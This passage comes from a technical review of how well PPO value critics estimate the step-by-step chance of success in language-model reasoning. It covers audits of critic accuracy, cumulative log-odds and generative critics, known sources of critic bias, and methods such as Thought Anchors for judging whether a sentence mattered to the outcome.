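In the most direct test of the first premise, Liang and colleagues labelled each step by its function in the reasoning, such as analysing the problem or carrying out a calculation, and correlated changes in the critic's estimate with changes in the measured success rate. The correlation was near zero for analysis and for carrying out a plan, which together made up about 90 per cent of the steps. For these steps, a rise or fall in the estimate was almost useless for predicting how much the chance of success had changed.

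A modified critic that also received other graded attempts at the same problem as input reached a correlation of about 0.2 with the measured changes. This is a clear improvement for training, but it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance in those changes.

### Does the critic at least get the direction right?

A value curve might be useful even if its exact values are wrong, as long as it rises at helpful steps and falls at harmful ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic's estimate and the measured success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points in a response. They used Qwen3-8B-Base and saved the policy and critic every 100 updates, up to 500. At each stage, the policy wrote 512 responses, eight to each of 64 training problems. They then measured success rates by running 128 rollouts at nine points in each response, from 10 to 90 per cent of its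 length.

The critic's estimate and the measured success rate moved in the same direction 50.34 per cent of the time at the first stage and 45.91 per cent at the last, which is about as often as expected by chance. More training improved the policy but didn't make the critic better at predicting whether the chance of success was rising or falling.

Agreement can fall below half without the critic having learned the reverse of the truth. True value often changes through many small rises and a few large falls. If a critic's estimates tend to drift downwards as a response gets longer, they will disagree with most of the small rises, even if the drift has nothing to do with the individual steps.

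Rollout noise also limits how high the agreement can go. If both points have a true value of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 128 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.06, so the direction of a small measured change may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues dropped all intervals in which the two measured success rates were identical, which left 1,991 of 4,096 at the last stage. A stricter version of the test kept only changes larger than one standard error, which left 1,339. If noise were the main reason for the poor agreement, the stricter test should give clearly better results. But in a related experiment with a fixed policy, described below, it raised the score of ordinary critics by less than one percentage point.

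The points are also far apart. A tenth of a long response can be several hundred tokens, so each interval usually contains many steps, and a rise and a fall within it may cancel out. The percentages therefore describe stretches of reasoning, and interpreting single sentences requires finer-grained information from the critic.

The printed examples are more extreme. One is the response whose chance of success fell by 0.992 across the claim "The only solution is x=0". The policy had correctly reduced the case a = 0 to sin²x = 0, which holds at every multiple of π, so the claim is false. The critic's estimate rose by 0.036 across that claim, so it would not have helped a reader find the mistake. In another response, the measured value rose by 0.430 across the correct step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4", but the critic's estimate fell. These cases show that a critic can fail this badly but not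 how often it does, because Wang and colleagues picked them as illustrations.

### The log-odds identity

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the design of ordinary critics, which compute a separate value for each prefix and do not represent the change from one prefix to the next. They propose TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO), a critic built from these changes and based on an identity about true values.

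The identity uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is 0 for p = 0.5, about 2.2 for p = 0.9 and about −2.2 for p = 0.1. Suppose the policy is at prefix sₜ and writes token aₜ. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of success as the old odds multiplied by a ratio:

Pr(R = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) / Pr(R = 0 | sₜ, aₜ) = [ Pr(R = 1 | sₜ) / Pr(R = 0 | sₜ) ] × [ Pr(aₜ | sₜ, R = 1) / Pr(aₜ | sₜ, R = 0) ]

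Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since the probability of success is the true value,

logit V(sₜ₊₁) − logit V(sₜ) = ln( Pr(aₜ | sₜ, R = 1) / Pr(aₜ | sₜ, R = 0) )

The right-hand side compares how often the token appears in successful continuations with how often it appears in failed ones. A token equally common in both leaves the value unchanged. The identity holds for a fixed policy with rewards of 0 and 1, as long as neither outcome is certain. The same algebra applies to a whole step.

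In the multiplication of 17 × 24, for example, the correct product had a probability of 0.98. The success rate was 81 per cent after the correct product and 10 per cent after a wrong one. The correct product therefore appears in 99.7 per cent of successful continuations and 91.2 per cent of failed ones, a ratio of about 1.09, so it raises the log-odds of success by only 0.09. A wrong product appears in 0.25 per cent of successes and 8.8 per cent of failures, so it lowers the log-odds by 3.56.

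In log-odds form, a value change measures how strongly a step is evidence of the outcome. The correct product is weak evidence because the policy writes it almost every time, including when it later fails for some other reason. Success can still depend on a step that is weak evidence of it, so using log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't remove the problem with likely steps.

### A critic that adds up changes

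Applied again and again, the identity gives the log-odds at any prefix as the log-odds at the start plus all the changes since then. TPPO's critic has the same form. At each position the network outputs one number f(sᵢ), and the estimate is

v(sₜ) = σ( f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ) )

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The first output sets the starting level, and each later output moves the estimate up or down.

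The critic still learns only from final outcomes, through cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the critic assigns less probability to the outcome that occurred. Unlike an ordinary critic's output, which affects only one estimate, each output here affects all later estimates, so its training signal is the sum of the errors at those positions.

Wang and colleagues point out that writing a critic's estimates as a running sum of log-odds changes doesn't guarantee that the learned changes are correct. Any sequence of estimates between 0 and 1 can be written this way, including a flat or misleading one. This form makes some curves easier to learn, but the identity describes true values and doesn't ensure that the critic's estimates match them.

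Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this design alone by holding the policy fixed and training three critics on its responses. The table gives the share of changes whose direction each critic got right, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Critic | All nonzero measured changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.51% (49.15–51.79) | 51.19% (49.57–52.69) |
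| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.70% (49.29–52.13) | 51.14% (49.54–52.74) |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.71% (51.67–53.77) | 53.94% (52.59–55.33) |

The results of both ordinary critics are consistent with chance. The cumulative critic does better than chance, but it correctly classifies whether a stretch of reasoning helped or hurt only about 53% of the time, which is about two percentage points better than the ordinary critic with the same loss.

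The cumulative critic's advantage was larger when the policy and critic trained together. In the last four stages, it was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points, mainly because the ordinary critic's agreement fell. At the last stage, the cumulative critic was again correct about 52.7 per cent of the time.

Policies trained with the new critic averaged 45.9 per cent accuracy on seven sets of maths problems, compared with 37.5 per cent for ordinary PPO. This gain is far larger than the preceding figures might suggest, but it is consistent with them because the main runs used λ = 1, where a token's credit is R − v(sₜ). That credit depends on the level of the estimate, which a critic can improve without getting much better at predicting the direction of each change. A successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the critic's estimates show which reasoning steps the policy relies on.

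Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the credit agreed with a rollout-based reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than under ordinary PPO. This result provides little information about steps either, because the cumulative critic's estimates always lie between 0 and 1. R − v is therefore positive for every token of a right response and negative for every token of a wrong one, whatever the critic has learned.

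### Fixed policies and larger critics

The fixed-policy experiment counts against blaming these results on a policy that keeps changing while the critic learns to predict it. Shan and colleagues provide more evidence from an experiment that also froze the policy. Critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters ended up with very similar errors, although size did help critics that write out some reasoning before giving a score.

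Shan and colleagues repeated each training run with ten random seeds, and the final error varied sharply between seeds at every size. If two critics of the same policy have different errors on the same prefixes, their estimates must differ on at least some of those prefixes. At least some features of a value curve therefore depend on the critic's training seed, which is unrelated to how the policy reasons.

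All the policies in these comparisons have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger policies, such as those of Shen and colleagues, may be easier or harder to predict. Critic error stayed flat from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which gives no reason to expect that a bigger critic alone would solve the problem.

### A good judge of finished answers

A critic can judge finished responses very well even if it is inaccurate about individual steps. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted models to decline to answer when they were probably wrong. This requires a good estimate of the chance that an answer is right, and one candidate was the critic's estimate at the last token. The critic came from PPO training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems.

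Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70 per cent confident in each of a group of answers, about 70 per cent of them should be right. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, the critic had an error of 0.061, the lowest of the 15 models and variants compared. GPT-5 came next with 0.160. Versions of the 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to state their confidence in words had errors between 0.166 and 0.220.

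The comparison with GPT-5 favours the critic because the critic was trained on thousands of this policy's own successes and failures, while GPT-5 only received a prompt asking for its confidence. The critic also wasn't ahead on every test. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, its error was 0.070, compared with 0.032 for the best variant that stated its confidence in words. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge far from the critic's training data, the policy answered only 3 per cent of questions correctly, and the critic's estimates were much too high, with a calibration error of 0.665.

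A critic that is well calibrated at the last token may still estimate steps poorly, because at that point it is scoring a complete solution, including the answer. Measuring calibration in the middle of solutions would not reveal a flat curve either. The hypothetical critic that always outputs the prompt's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, because the prefixes it scores at 0.9 succeed 90 per cent of the time on average.

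Wu and colleagues also looked at the critic's estimates within solutions, hoping to use them to measure confidence in individual claims. The estimate fell when the policy wrote that it had found a contradiction, when it resorted to guessing or trying cases one by one, and when it used up its token budget without much progress. It rose when the policy verified a result or adopted a promising approach. But it did not fall at the earlier error that had caused the contradiction, so looking for the drop would lead to the sentence where the policy noticed the problem instead of the mistake itself. Nor did it rise at the earlier steps that had led to the verified result.

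Wu and colleagues attribute this to the critic's training target, because the critic predicts whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is correct. That can be only part of the explanation, because when an error ruins a solution, the chance of a right final answer falls at the error itself, as it did at the false claim about x = 0. A perfect critic's estimate would fall there too, well before the policy detected the error.

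The drop in the critic's estimate when the policy discovered the contradiction fits better with a critic that responds to the wording of the text, and Wu and colleagues describe the critic as acting like "a semantic classifier". The policy may have been likely to catch and repair the error, in which case the true value hardly fell at the error and the critic was right not to react. But an accurate estimate would already have reflected that likely repair, so it should not have dropped much when the policy discovered the contradiction either.

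There is little evidence for this pattern. It comes from preliminary experiments, illustrated by two AIME 2024 samples that show the critic's estimates but not measured success rates. Comparing the success rates of rollouts from just before and just after the original error would show whether the critic had missed a real fall in the chance of success.

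## Why critics are biased and how far repairs go

Critic errors have several known causes. Some tilt the whole value curve upwards or downwards, and others keep it flat where the true value changes. Researchers have found repairs for most of them, and these often improve the policy a lot. Few have checked whether the repaired critic is also more accurate about individual steps.

### Starting from a reward model

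In training on human preferences, developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, the network that scores finished responses, since both networks turn text into a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this fails on long reasoning. A reward model learns to score only the last token of a response, and it tends to give lower scores at earlier tokens because the text is incomplete. A critic copied from it therefore starts with value estimates that rise along the response, however good or bad the reasoning is.

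This slope biases the credit that tokens get in training. Suppose the estimate climbs from 0.2 to 0.6 only because the text gets longer. At λ = 1, where a token's credit is R − v(sₜ), the first token gets 0.4 more credit than the last, in right and wrong responses alike. At λ = 0.95, a common default, Yuan and colleagues also found that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage was overestimated. The policy came to favour early tokens, its responses became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME problems fell. The program that checked the answers gave no bonus for short responses, so Yuan and colleagues attribute the change in length to the critic.

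Their repair is value pretraining. They hold the policy fixed, collect its responses and train the critic on the outcomes before the policy starts to learn. With this change, response length no longer collapsed. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made value pretraining part of a larger recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model. The full recipe scored 60 on AIME 2024. Without value pretraining it scored 11, not far above ordinary PPO's 5.

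These are final task scores. Yuan and colleagues also plot the critic's loss and its average behaviour at each position, but neither plot tests its estimates for single steps. A critic that gave every prefix the prompt's average success rate would also have no false slope. During pretraining the loss fell quickly and then slowly, and they interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens are advantageous. But the loss could fall the same way if the critic were learning which problems are hard.

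When a program checks the answers, there may be no reward model to copy, and the critic can start as a language model with a new value head. Shen and colleagues found a different problem in this case. With v = w·h, the error signal for the head's weights w is proportional to the hidden state h, while the signal for the rest of the network is proportional to w, whose values start very small. In a 35-billion-parameter critic, the head had 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99 per cent of the squared gradient in the first ten updates. A common safeguard shrinks any update above a size limit, so the head's large gradient also reduced how much the rest of the network learned. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of shrunken updates from 99.7 to 12.5 per cent, but did little to improve the finished critic's fit, since its final loss was about 0.20 with either limit.

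### A reward that fades on the way back

The training target can introduce an error of its own. With λ below 1, the target mixes the final reward with the critic's later estimates:

target(sₜ) = (1 − λ)·[v(sₜ₊₁) + λv(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹v(sₜ₊ₙ)] + λⁿR

where n is the number of later prefixes that have an estimate. The weights add up to 1, so the critic's own estimates gain whatever weight the reward loses. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight halves about every 14 tokens. A hundred tokens before the end it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and the other 99.4 per cent of the target consists of the critic's own output. Reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens. At nearly all of them, the critic learns to agree with what it will estimate a few dozen tokens later, including any errors in those estimates.

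The same mismatch had turned up before anyone trained language models this way. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, studied agents that learned to walk in a physics simulation. The agents' value networks fitted their GAE targets with small errors, even on new data, but their estimates were off by about 50 per cent when measured against the true value function. The networks still helped, since agents that trained without any value estimate earned almost ten times less reward. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, later found that such networks get stuck in poor solutions that small adjustments can't improve. They searched among randomly altered copies of the network for a better fit, which raised the agents' returns.

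Yuan and colleagues remove the fading by setting λ to 1 for the critic's target while keeping a lower λ for the policy's credit. Their evidence that this separation matters is ambiguous. On AIME problems, the full method scored 41.9 and the version without the separation scored 29.4. That version probably used λ = 1 for both networks, because a run with that setting also scored 29.4 and the two scores also matched on a set of science questions. If so, the lower score reflects noisy updates to the policy, not a fading reward. *VAPO* provides better evidence, since removing the separation there lowered the score from 60 to 33, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the fading.

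Yue and colleagues introduced the rule that the λ used to compute the policy's credit should grow with the length of the response, and later recipes adopted it with a different constant. They set λ to 1 − 1/(0.05T) for a response of T tokens, which gives 0.998 for 10,000 tokens. A token's credit then depends mainly on the next 500 tokens or so, and the final reward has almost no weight except near the end. For most of the response, the policy was therefore learning from smoothed changes in the critic's estimate. Pure noise is unlikely to have raised its score to 60, so those changes probably contained some information about progress over hundreds of tokens. This evidence is indirect, because the recipe also trained the policy to imitate its own correct responses, which requires no critic.

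### One outcome for thousands of tokens

With λ = 1 the reward no longer fades, but every prefix of a response has the same target again. Counting tokens therefore greatly overstates how much data the critic has. In one of Shen and colleagues' experiments, the critic trained on 740 million tokens, each with its own term in the loss, but those tokens came from only 65,536 responses, with one outcome each.

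Single outcomes are also noisy. If one kind of step leads to success 50 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 800 responses with each kind. Differences between prompts are much easier to learn, because the policy nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others. A network that reduces its error where this is easiest will first learn to tell prompts apart, which may be why the audited critics had such flat curves.

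Noise also differs between prompts. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.14 for a problem it solves 2 per cent of the time. Gonzalez (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that noisier prompts can dominate the critic's updates, and therefore divided each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled returns. The paper reports stable training and better task performance than ordinary PPO and *VAPO* on coding, mathematics and search. Neither result shows whether the critic became more accurate at valuing individual steps.

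Memorization makes some estimates look better than they are. Responses to one prompt share that prompt and often begin with similar sentences, so a critic that has memorized how often each training problem gets solved can give good estimates early in a response. An accurate estimate after the opening steps therefore need not depend on anything in those steps. The memorized solve rate helps less with later prefixes, which are nearly all unique. This would help explain why the critic's error grew as the response went on in both audits with 256 rollouts per prefix.

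There is some evidence that critics overfit. After a fixed amount of policy training, Yuan and colleagues got an AIME score of 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 steps and 25.1 with 150. They suspect that the longest pretraining hurt the critic's ability to generalize. The evidence is weak, because the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts did not fall when pretraining increased from 100 to 150 steps.

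### A policy that keeps changing

Even a critic that learned perfectly from earlier responses can be wrong about current ones, because the policy has changed. When Shen and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy, its responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct 5.0 per cent of the time at the beginning of training and 61.8 per cent of the time after 1,600 updates. A critic that learned from the early responses could reasonably treat great length as a sign of failure. If it kept that association, its estimates would fall late in any long response, even one in which the newer policy was about to succeed.

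Their repair is to pretrain the critic on responses from policies of different strengths, so that it gets examples of long responses that end well. Early in the main training, this critic had a lower loss and a higher explained variance than one pretrained only on the initial policy's responses. The second critic then narrowed the gap. The final policies averaged 80.8 and 79.9 on seven benchmarks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data variety, because the first critic also trained on five times as many responses.

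Mixing policies can, in principle, bias the critic. If a weak policy and a strong one both write the same prefix, the critic's best estimate is an average of their success rates, which is not the true value for either. Shen and colleagues correct for this by continuing to train the critic on the current policy's responses.

They checked the critic against fresh rollouts only at the prompt, where its estimate before any reasoning rose and fell with the measured average reward across problems. For positions within a response, they offer two examples. One is the curve that rises at the candidate values and again at 4/5. In the other, a multiple-choice problem, the policy computes a value of 0.1622 and notices that it is close to option H, 0.1614. The estimate, which had been negative (less than even odds on their scale), then climbs sharply towards zero. This rise is weaker evidence than it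 looks, because the critic could use the near match with an option as a cue without following the calculation. Without rollouts from within the response, we can't tell how much the chance of success rose, or whether it had already risen during the calculation.

Developers sometimes discard responses that hit the length limit, which can also bias a critic. Gonzalez points out that the remaining data then describe success only among finished responses. Suppose 30 per cent of continuations from a prefix hit the limit and fail, while 80 per cent of the others succeed. The true value is 0.56, but a critic trained on the finished responses would learn 0.80. The error is largest where the policy has started to ramble, which is where a reader would want the curve to fall. Gonzalez's solution is to discard these responses from the policy's training data but keep them in the critic's.

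### Estimating progress from the known answer

Another way to avoid a badly trained critic is to use none, as *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does. *OPPO* uses the log-odds identity behind TPPO. How common each token is in successful and failed continuations can't be observed, so *OPPO* approximates those two frequencies with a language model that scores each token of the response twice, once with the correct answer added to the prompt and once without it. It treats the log of the ratio between the two probabilities as the token's evidence for success. Starting from the success rate of a group of responses to the same prompt, it adds up this evidence to get a running estimate without any rollouts from the middle of a response.

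The estimate has a built-in error because its second probability should come from failed continuations, but the model's ordinary probability covers successful and failed ones together. Suppose a token raises the true value from 0.5 to 0.8. It is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common among successful continuations as among all continuations, and four times as common as among failed ones. Multiplying even odds by 4 gives the correct value of 0.8, but the method multiplies them by 1.6 and gets only 0.62. Even with perfect probabilities, it would understate this rise by more than half. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is worst near a value of 0.5.

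A model that has the answer in its prompt may also favour words that go with the answer, whether or not they help the policy reach it. Li and colleagues found that such tokens get positive evidence even in wrong responses. They therefore use only the size of each estimated change and take its direction from the final outcome, so every token in a wrong response gets negative credit before the final normalization. When they instead kept the direction of each estimated change, as a value curve does, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 49.5 to 43.0, below GRPO's 46.4.

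Their accuracy test compares the running estimate with the final outcome at four points in 500 responses. The mean squared error was 0.071 a quarter of the way through a response and 0.042 at the end, and a 32-billion-parameter scorer reduced it to 0.028. These errors are small, but a single estimate per prompt might also have a small error. The test doesn't check individual steps with rollouts.

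### What a single forward pass can compute

The repairs so far assume that a standard critic could represent the true value if it had better data and training. Shan and colleagues doubt this because a standard critic produces each estimate in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, and some values may require a longer sequence of computations than that allows.

The argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. The class TC⁰ contains those a circuit can solve in a fixed number of highly parallel stages, however large the input. Earlier work had shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision stay within TC⁰. Other work had constructed decision problems in which computing the value is as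 hard as anything in P. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P. If they are right, no standard critic can compute all of those values, and adding parameters without adding sequential steps won't help. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve any problem in P if it can write enough of them.

Suppose a policy has to apply a rule 500 times and writes only, "After 500 rounds the counter stands at 7." Its success depends on whether 7 is right, and there may be no faster way to find out than to work through the rounds. If the policy had written out every round, a single pass of the critic could compare every line with the one before it in parallel. Long written reasoning therefore makes it easier to check what the policy has done so far, but predicting what it will do next may still require many steps.

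The theorem is weaker than the conclusion Shan and colleagues want to draw. It concerns the value under the best possible policy, whereas a critic estimates the value under one actual policy. It also shows only that some hard cases exist, and mathematics problems may not be among them. Their critic writes about 300 tokens per estimate, a limitation they acknowledge, while the theory allows the length to grow with the problem.

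The GenAC method applies this idea to a generative critic, which reasons in words before giving a rating from 0 to 10. The critic first learns the format through fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-5. It is then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (R − v)², where v is its rating divided by 10. On average, this reward is highest when v equals the true value, as in ordinary critic training.

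Generative critics were tested in the same frozen-policy experiment in which standard critics, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had not improved reliably with size. The test covered 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with sixteen rollouts from each prefix. The generative critics had lower errors than the standard critics at every size, improved steadily as they grew, and varied much less across the ten random seeds.

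This agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm it. Standard critics of the same size ended up with sharply different errors, which suggests a training problem. If the main obstacle were a limit on what the network can compute, their errors should have been similar. The generative critic also differs from the standard ones in more than its reasoning, since it has no new value head to train and its prompt describes the policy. Testing a critic that gives its rating in language, but without reasoning first, would help separate these explanations.

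Shen and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that size doesn't help. Their 397-billion-parameter critic reached a lower and steadier training loss than their 35-billion-parameter one. But the larger critic had more data and predicted a different policy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

Shan and colleagues also tested how well a repaired critic compares steps, which is unusual. They generated eight candidate segments for each of 1,024 problems, measured each candidate's value with 32 rollouts, and checked how often the critic's top choice had the highest measured value.

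| Candidates | Random choice | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

These figures probably understate both critics' accuracy. An average of 32 rollouts has a standard error of up to 0.09, so among candidates of similar value, which one measures best is partly luck. Even so, the generative critic is clearly better. The row for two candidates is the most relevant to reliance, because one would estimate the direction of an intervention effect by comparing a step with one alternative. The generative critic got this comparison wrong 29 per cent of the time, and the standard critic 40 per cent.

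The generative critic is less suitable for drawing a value curve. Its segments average about 120 tokens, so one segment can span several sentences. It gives whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, so its value estimates can only change in steps of 0.1. When the policy writes the correct product in 17 × 24, the true value rises by 0.014. Rounding would either hide this rise or inflate it to 0.1, about seven times its true size. The critic also samples new reasoning for each prefix, so two ratings may differ by chance.

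Training with GenAC gave an average score of 51.9 per cent on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.4 for a pretrained standard critic and 50.2 for GRPO. Two further runs with the standard critic scored 51.2 and 50.9, so GenAC's advantage over it is about one point. Each GenAC training iteration took roughly twice as much computation as a PPO iteration.

### Why GPT-5 makes a poor critic

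GPT-5, a strong general model with no training for the task, estimated values less accurately than the generative critic, which was trained from a far weaker model. Shan and colleagues gave both models the same prefixes and asked for the same rating. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, a typical error of about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained critic's mean squared error was 0.051, a typical error of about 0.23.

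The question was how often one particular 8-billion-parameter model would succeed from a partial solution. GPT-5 can solve many of these problems and could probably find most of the mistakes in a partial solution, but that isn't enough to answer the question. Suppose the partial solution sets up the right equation and leaves a difficult integral. A strong model might finish it 95 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent. Both figures are correct for the same text, so nobody could tell from the text alone which one applies. Mistakes raise the same difficulty, because one model may notice and repair a mistake that another builds on.

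Another comparison supports this explanation. When the prompt also gave the policy's size and average success rate, GPT-5's error fell from 0.164 to 0.129. The partial solutions were the same, so the improvement had to come from the information about the policy. Much of the remaining gap between GPT-5 and the trained critic probably comes from what the critic learned from the policy's successes and failures, though some may come from practice in using the scale. The critic's error was 0.137 after fine-tuning on GPT-5's reasoning alone, and it fell to 0.051 only after training on outcomes.

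A value curve should therefore always be labeled with the policy it describes. A strong model's marking of promising and unpromising steps in another model's reasoning is closer to a teacher's assessment of the text than to a value curve for that model. A critic trained for an earlier version of the policy has the same problem to a lesser degree.

It is harder to judge how well a critic handles unfamiliar problems. On AIME 2024, the standard critic's error was 0.052 and the generative critic's was 0.025, a much larger relative gap than on problems like those in training. Shan and colleagues take this as a sign that the generative critic relies less on memorized patterns. But the policy before training probably failed most AIME problems, so most true values were probably near 0. A critic could get a low error by recognizing that the problems are hard, without judging any steps correctly.

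### A critic that gives reasons

Unlike a value head, the generative critic also writes a justification for each estimate. Shan and colleagues give the example of a problem about where two curves have parallel tangents. After a correct beginning, the critic rates the chance of success at 0.6. When the policy then wrongly dismisses a valid solution, the critic describes the mistake and lowers its rating to 0.1. The standard critic's estimates for the same response are less informative and partly misleading. Shan and colleagues describe the new critic's credit assignment as interpretable.

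The error and ranking tests show that the critic's ratings are better on average, but no comparable evidence supports its written justifications. During reinforcement learning, the critic's reward depends only on the rating and on whether a program can read it, so a justification that names the wrong mistake earns full reward if the rating is good. The style of the justifications comes from GPT-5, and the prompt tells the critic to look for progress, errors and confusion. The critic would therefore tend to write about errors even if its rating came mostly from the difficulty of the problem. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the style and the prompt make the justifications more plausible without showing that they are faithful.

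Researchers could test the critic's words as they test a policy's reasoning. They could delete the sentence in which the critic identifies a mistake, or replace it with one that approves the step, and let the critic finish. If the rating stays at 0.1, the sentence did not produce it. They could also insert a harmless but suspicious-looking step into a solution and, if the critic marks it as a mistake, use rollouts to check whether the success rate actually falls.

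Passing the first test would show only why the critic gave its rating, which is reading (b), and the critic is a separate model from the policy. In the tangent problem, the critic's text correctly identifies a mathematical error, but the policy might have reached the same wrong answer without that error. Testing whether the answer depended on it would require replacing the sentence containing the error in the policy's own reasoning and letting the policy continue.

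## Whether a change in success shows reliance

Replacing a sentence and letting the policy continue tests reliance directly. A value curve involves no replacement, so inferring reliance from it requires two further premises. The first is that the change in true value at a step measures the step's effect on success, and the second is that this effect shows whether the policy relied on the step. Both premises could be false even with a perfect critic, so this report again assumes a perfect critic for now.

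### Why a true value change is a causal effect

Suppose a policy writes "Wait" mostly on hard problems. Its responses with "Wait" will fail more often than the others even if the word does no harm, because hard problems make both the word and failure more likely.

A value change avoids this problem by holding the prefix fixed. The next token depends only on the prefix and a random draw, and the model's hidden states add no other influence, because it computes them from the same text. Two continuations of one prefix therefore begin differently only because of the draw, as if an experimenter had assigned the next step by lottery. If do(S) means forcing step S to occur, then

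Pr(R = 1 | prefix, do(S)) = Pr(R = 1 | prefix, S)

The success rate after S is the same whether the policy writes S on its own or someone makes it write S. Pan and colleagues expect agents that see only part of their surroundings to need more elaborate methods, but for a language model the prefix is enough as long as it contains everything the model reads.

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) extends the argument to whole episodes. It splits the return into the average return from the starting point, the effects of the agent's actions and the effects of chance in the environment. If a model only writes text, the environment contributes no chance of its own, and

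R = V(prompt) + the sum of all true value changes

The changes in the chance of success add up to the difference between the expected outcome and the actual one. An agent that searches the web also receives text it didn't write, and its chance of success may jump when a useful page arrives. That jump comes from the environment, so a reader shouldn't credit it to a reasoning step.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't fully establish the second premise. The factor 1 − p still shrinks the effect of likely steps, and the effect covers only one outcome, the reward.

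Accuracy on the policy's own text also doesn't guarantee accuracy on edited text. Suau describes an agent that picks up a key at one end of a corridor and earns a reward for opening the door at the other end. Once the agent always fetches the key first, its position is enough to tell whether it has the key. A value network trained on this agent could ignore the key and still be exactly right everywhere the agent normally goes. If someone took the key away halfway along the corridor, the estimate would stay high even though the true value had fallen sharply. Similarly, a critic could be exactly right about everything a policy writes but wrong about a version with one sentence changed. Measuring the effect of an intervention therefore requires rollouts from the changed text.

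### How Thought Anchors scores a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues compare a sentence with others that differ from it in meaning, instead of with the policy's usual choice. To score sentence S, they generate 100 rollouts from the point just before it, each beginning with a new sentence T, and 100 more from the point just after it. A program rates how similar each T is to S in meaning. They discard the rollouts in which the similarity reaches 0.8, the median in their data, and compare the final answers of the rest with those of the rollouts that follow S.

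For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P(a) be the share of rollouts that end in answer a after a different sentence, and Q(a) the share after S. The score is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

with one term for each possible answer. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

Discarding similar sentences removes the factor 1 − p. Without this filter, a fraction p of the first group of rollouts would contain S or its equivalent, so the two groups would give nearly the same answers when S is likely. The table shows the difference for two invented cases based on 17 × 24. In the first, the policy writes the correct product 17 × 20 = 340 with probability 0.98, and the calculation counts only whether the final answer is right. In the second, the policy makes a faulty "correction" half the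 time. With the correction, it answers 418 in 90 per cent of rollouts, 398 in 5 per cent and the right answer, 408, in 5 per cent. Without the correction, the shares of 418 and 398 are swapped.

| Measure | Correct product | Switch between wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| True value change | +0.014 | 0 |
| Score without the filter | 0.0006 | 0.77 |
| Score with the filter | 1.19 | 2.46 |

For the correct product, the unfiltered score is even more misleading than the value change, because the divergence between two similar distributions is roughly proportional to the square of their difference. The filtered score is large in both cases because it counts 398 and 418 as separate answers.

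Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They took one right and one wrong response to each problem, averaging 144 sentences per response, and left out sentences that came after the answer had settled. Plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, scored higher than recalled facts and calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama showed the same pattern.

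In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, but the model first reasoned towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s, and its success rate fell steadily over several sentences. The success rate rose sharply when the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. A perfect critic's curve would also rise at that sentence, because the policy was far from certain to write it. When the experimenters instead forced the model to answer immediately, they missed the sentence's importance, because deciding to convert the number helps only after the model has done the conversion.

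The low scores for calculations are less certain than the high scores for plans. The sentences "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 20 = 350" differ in one digit, so a program that compares meanings would probably rate them as nearly the same. The filter would then discard the rollouts with the wrong product, which matter most. It would keep the rollouts in which the policy wrote something else first, and in many of those the policy could still do the multiplication later. The score for a calculation may therefore measure the effect of postponing it rather than the effect of getting it wrong.

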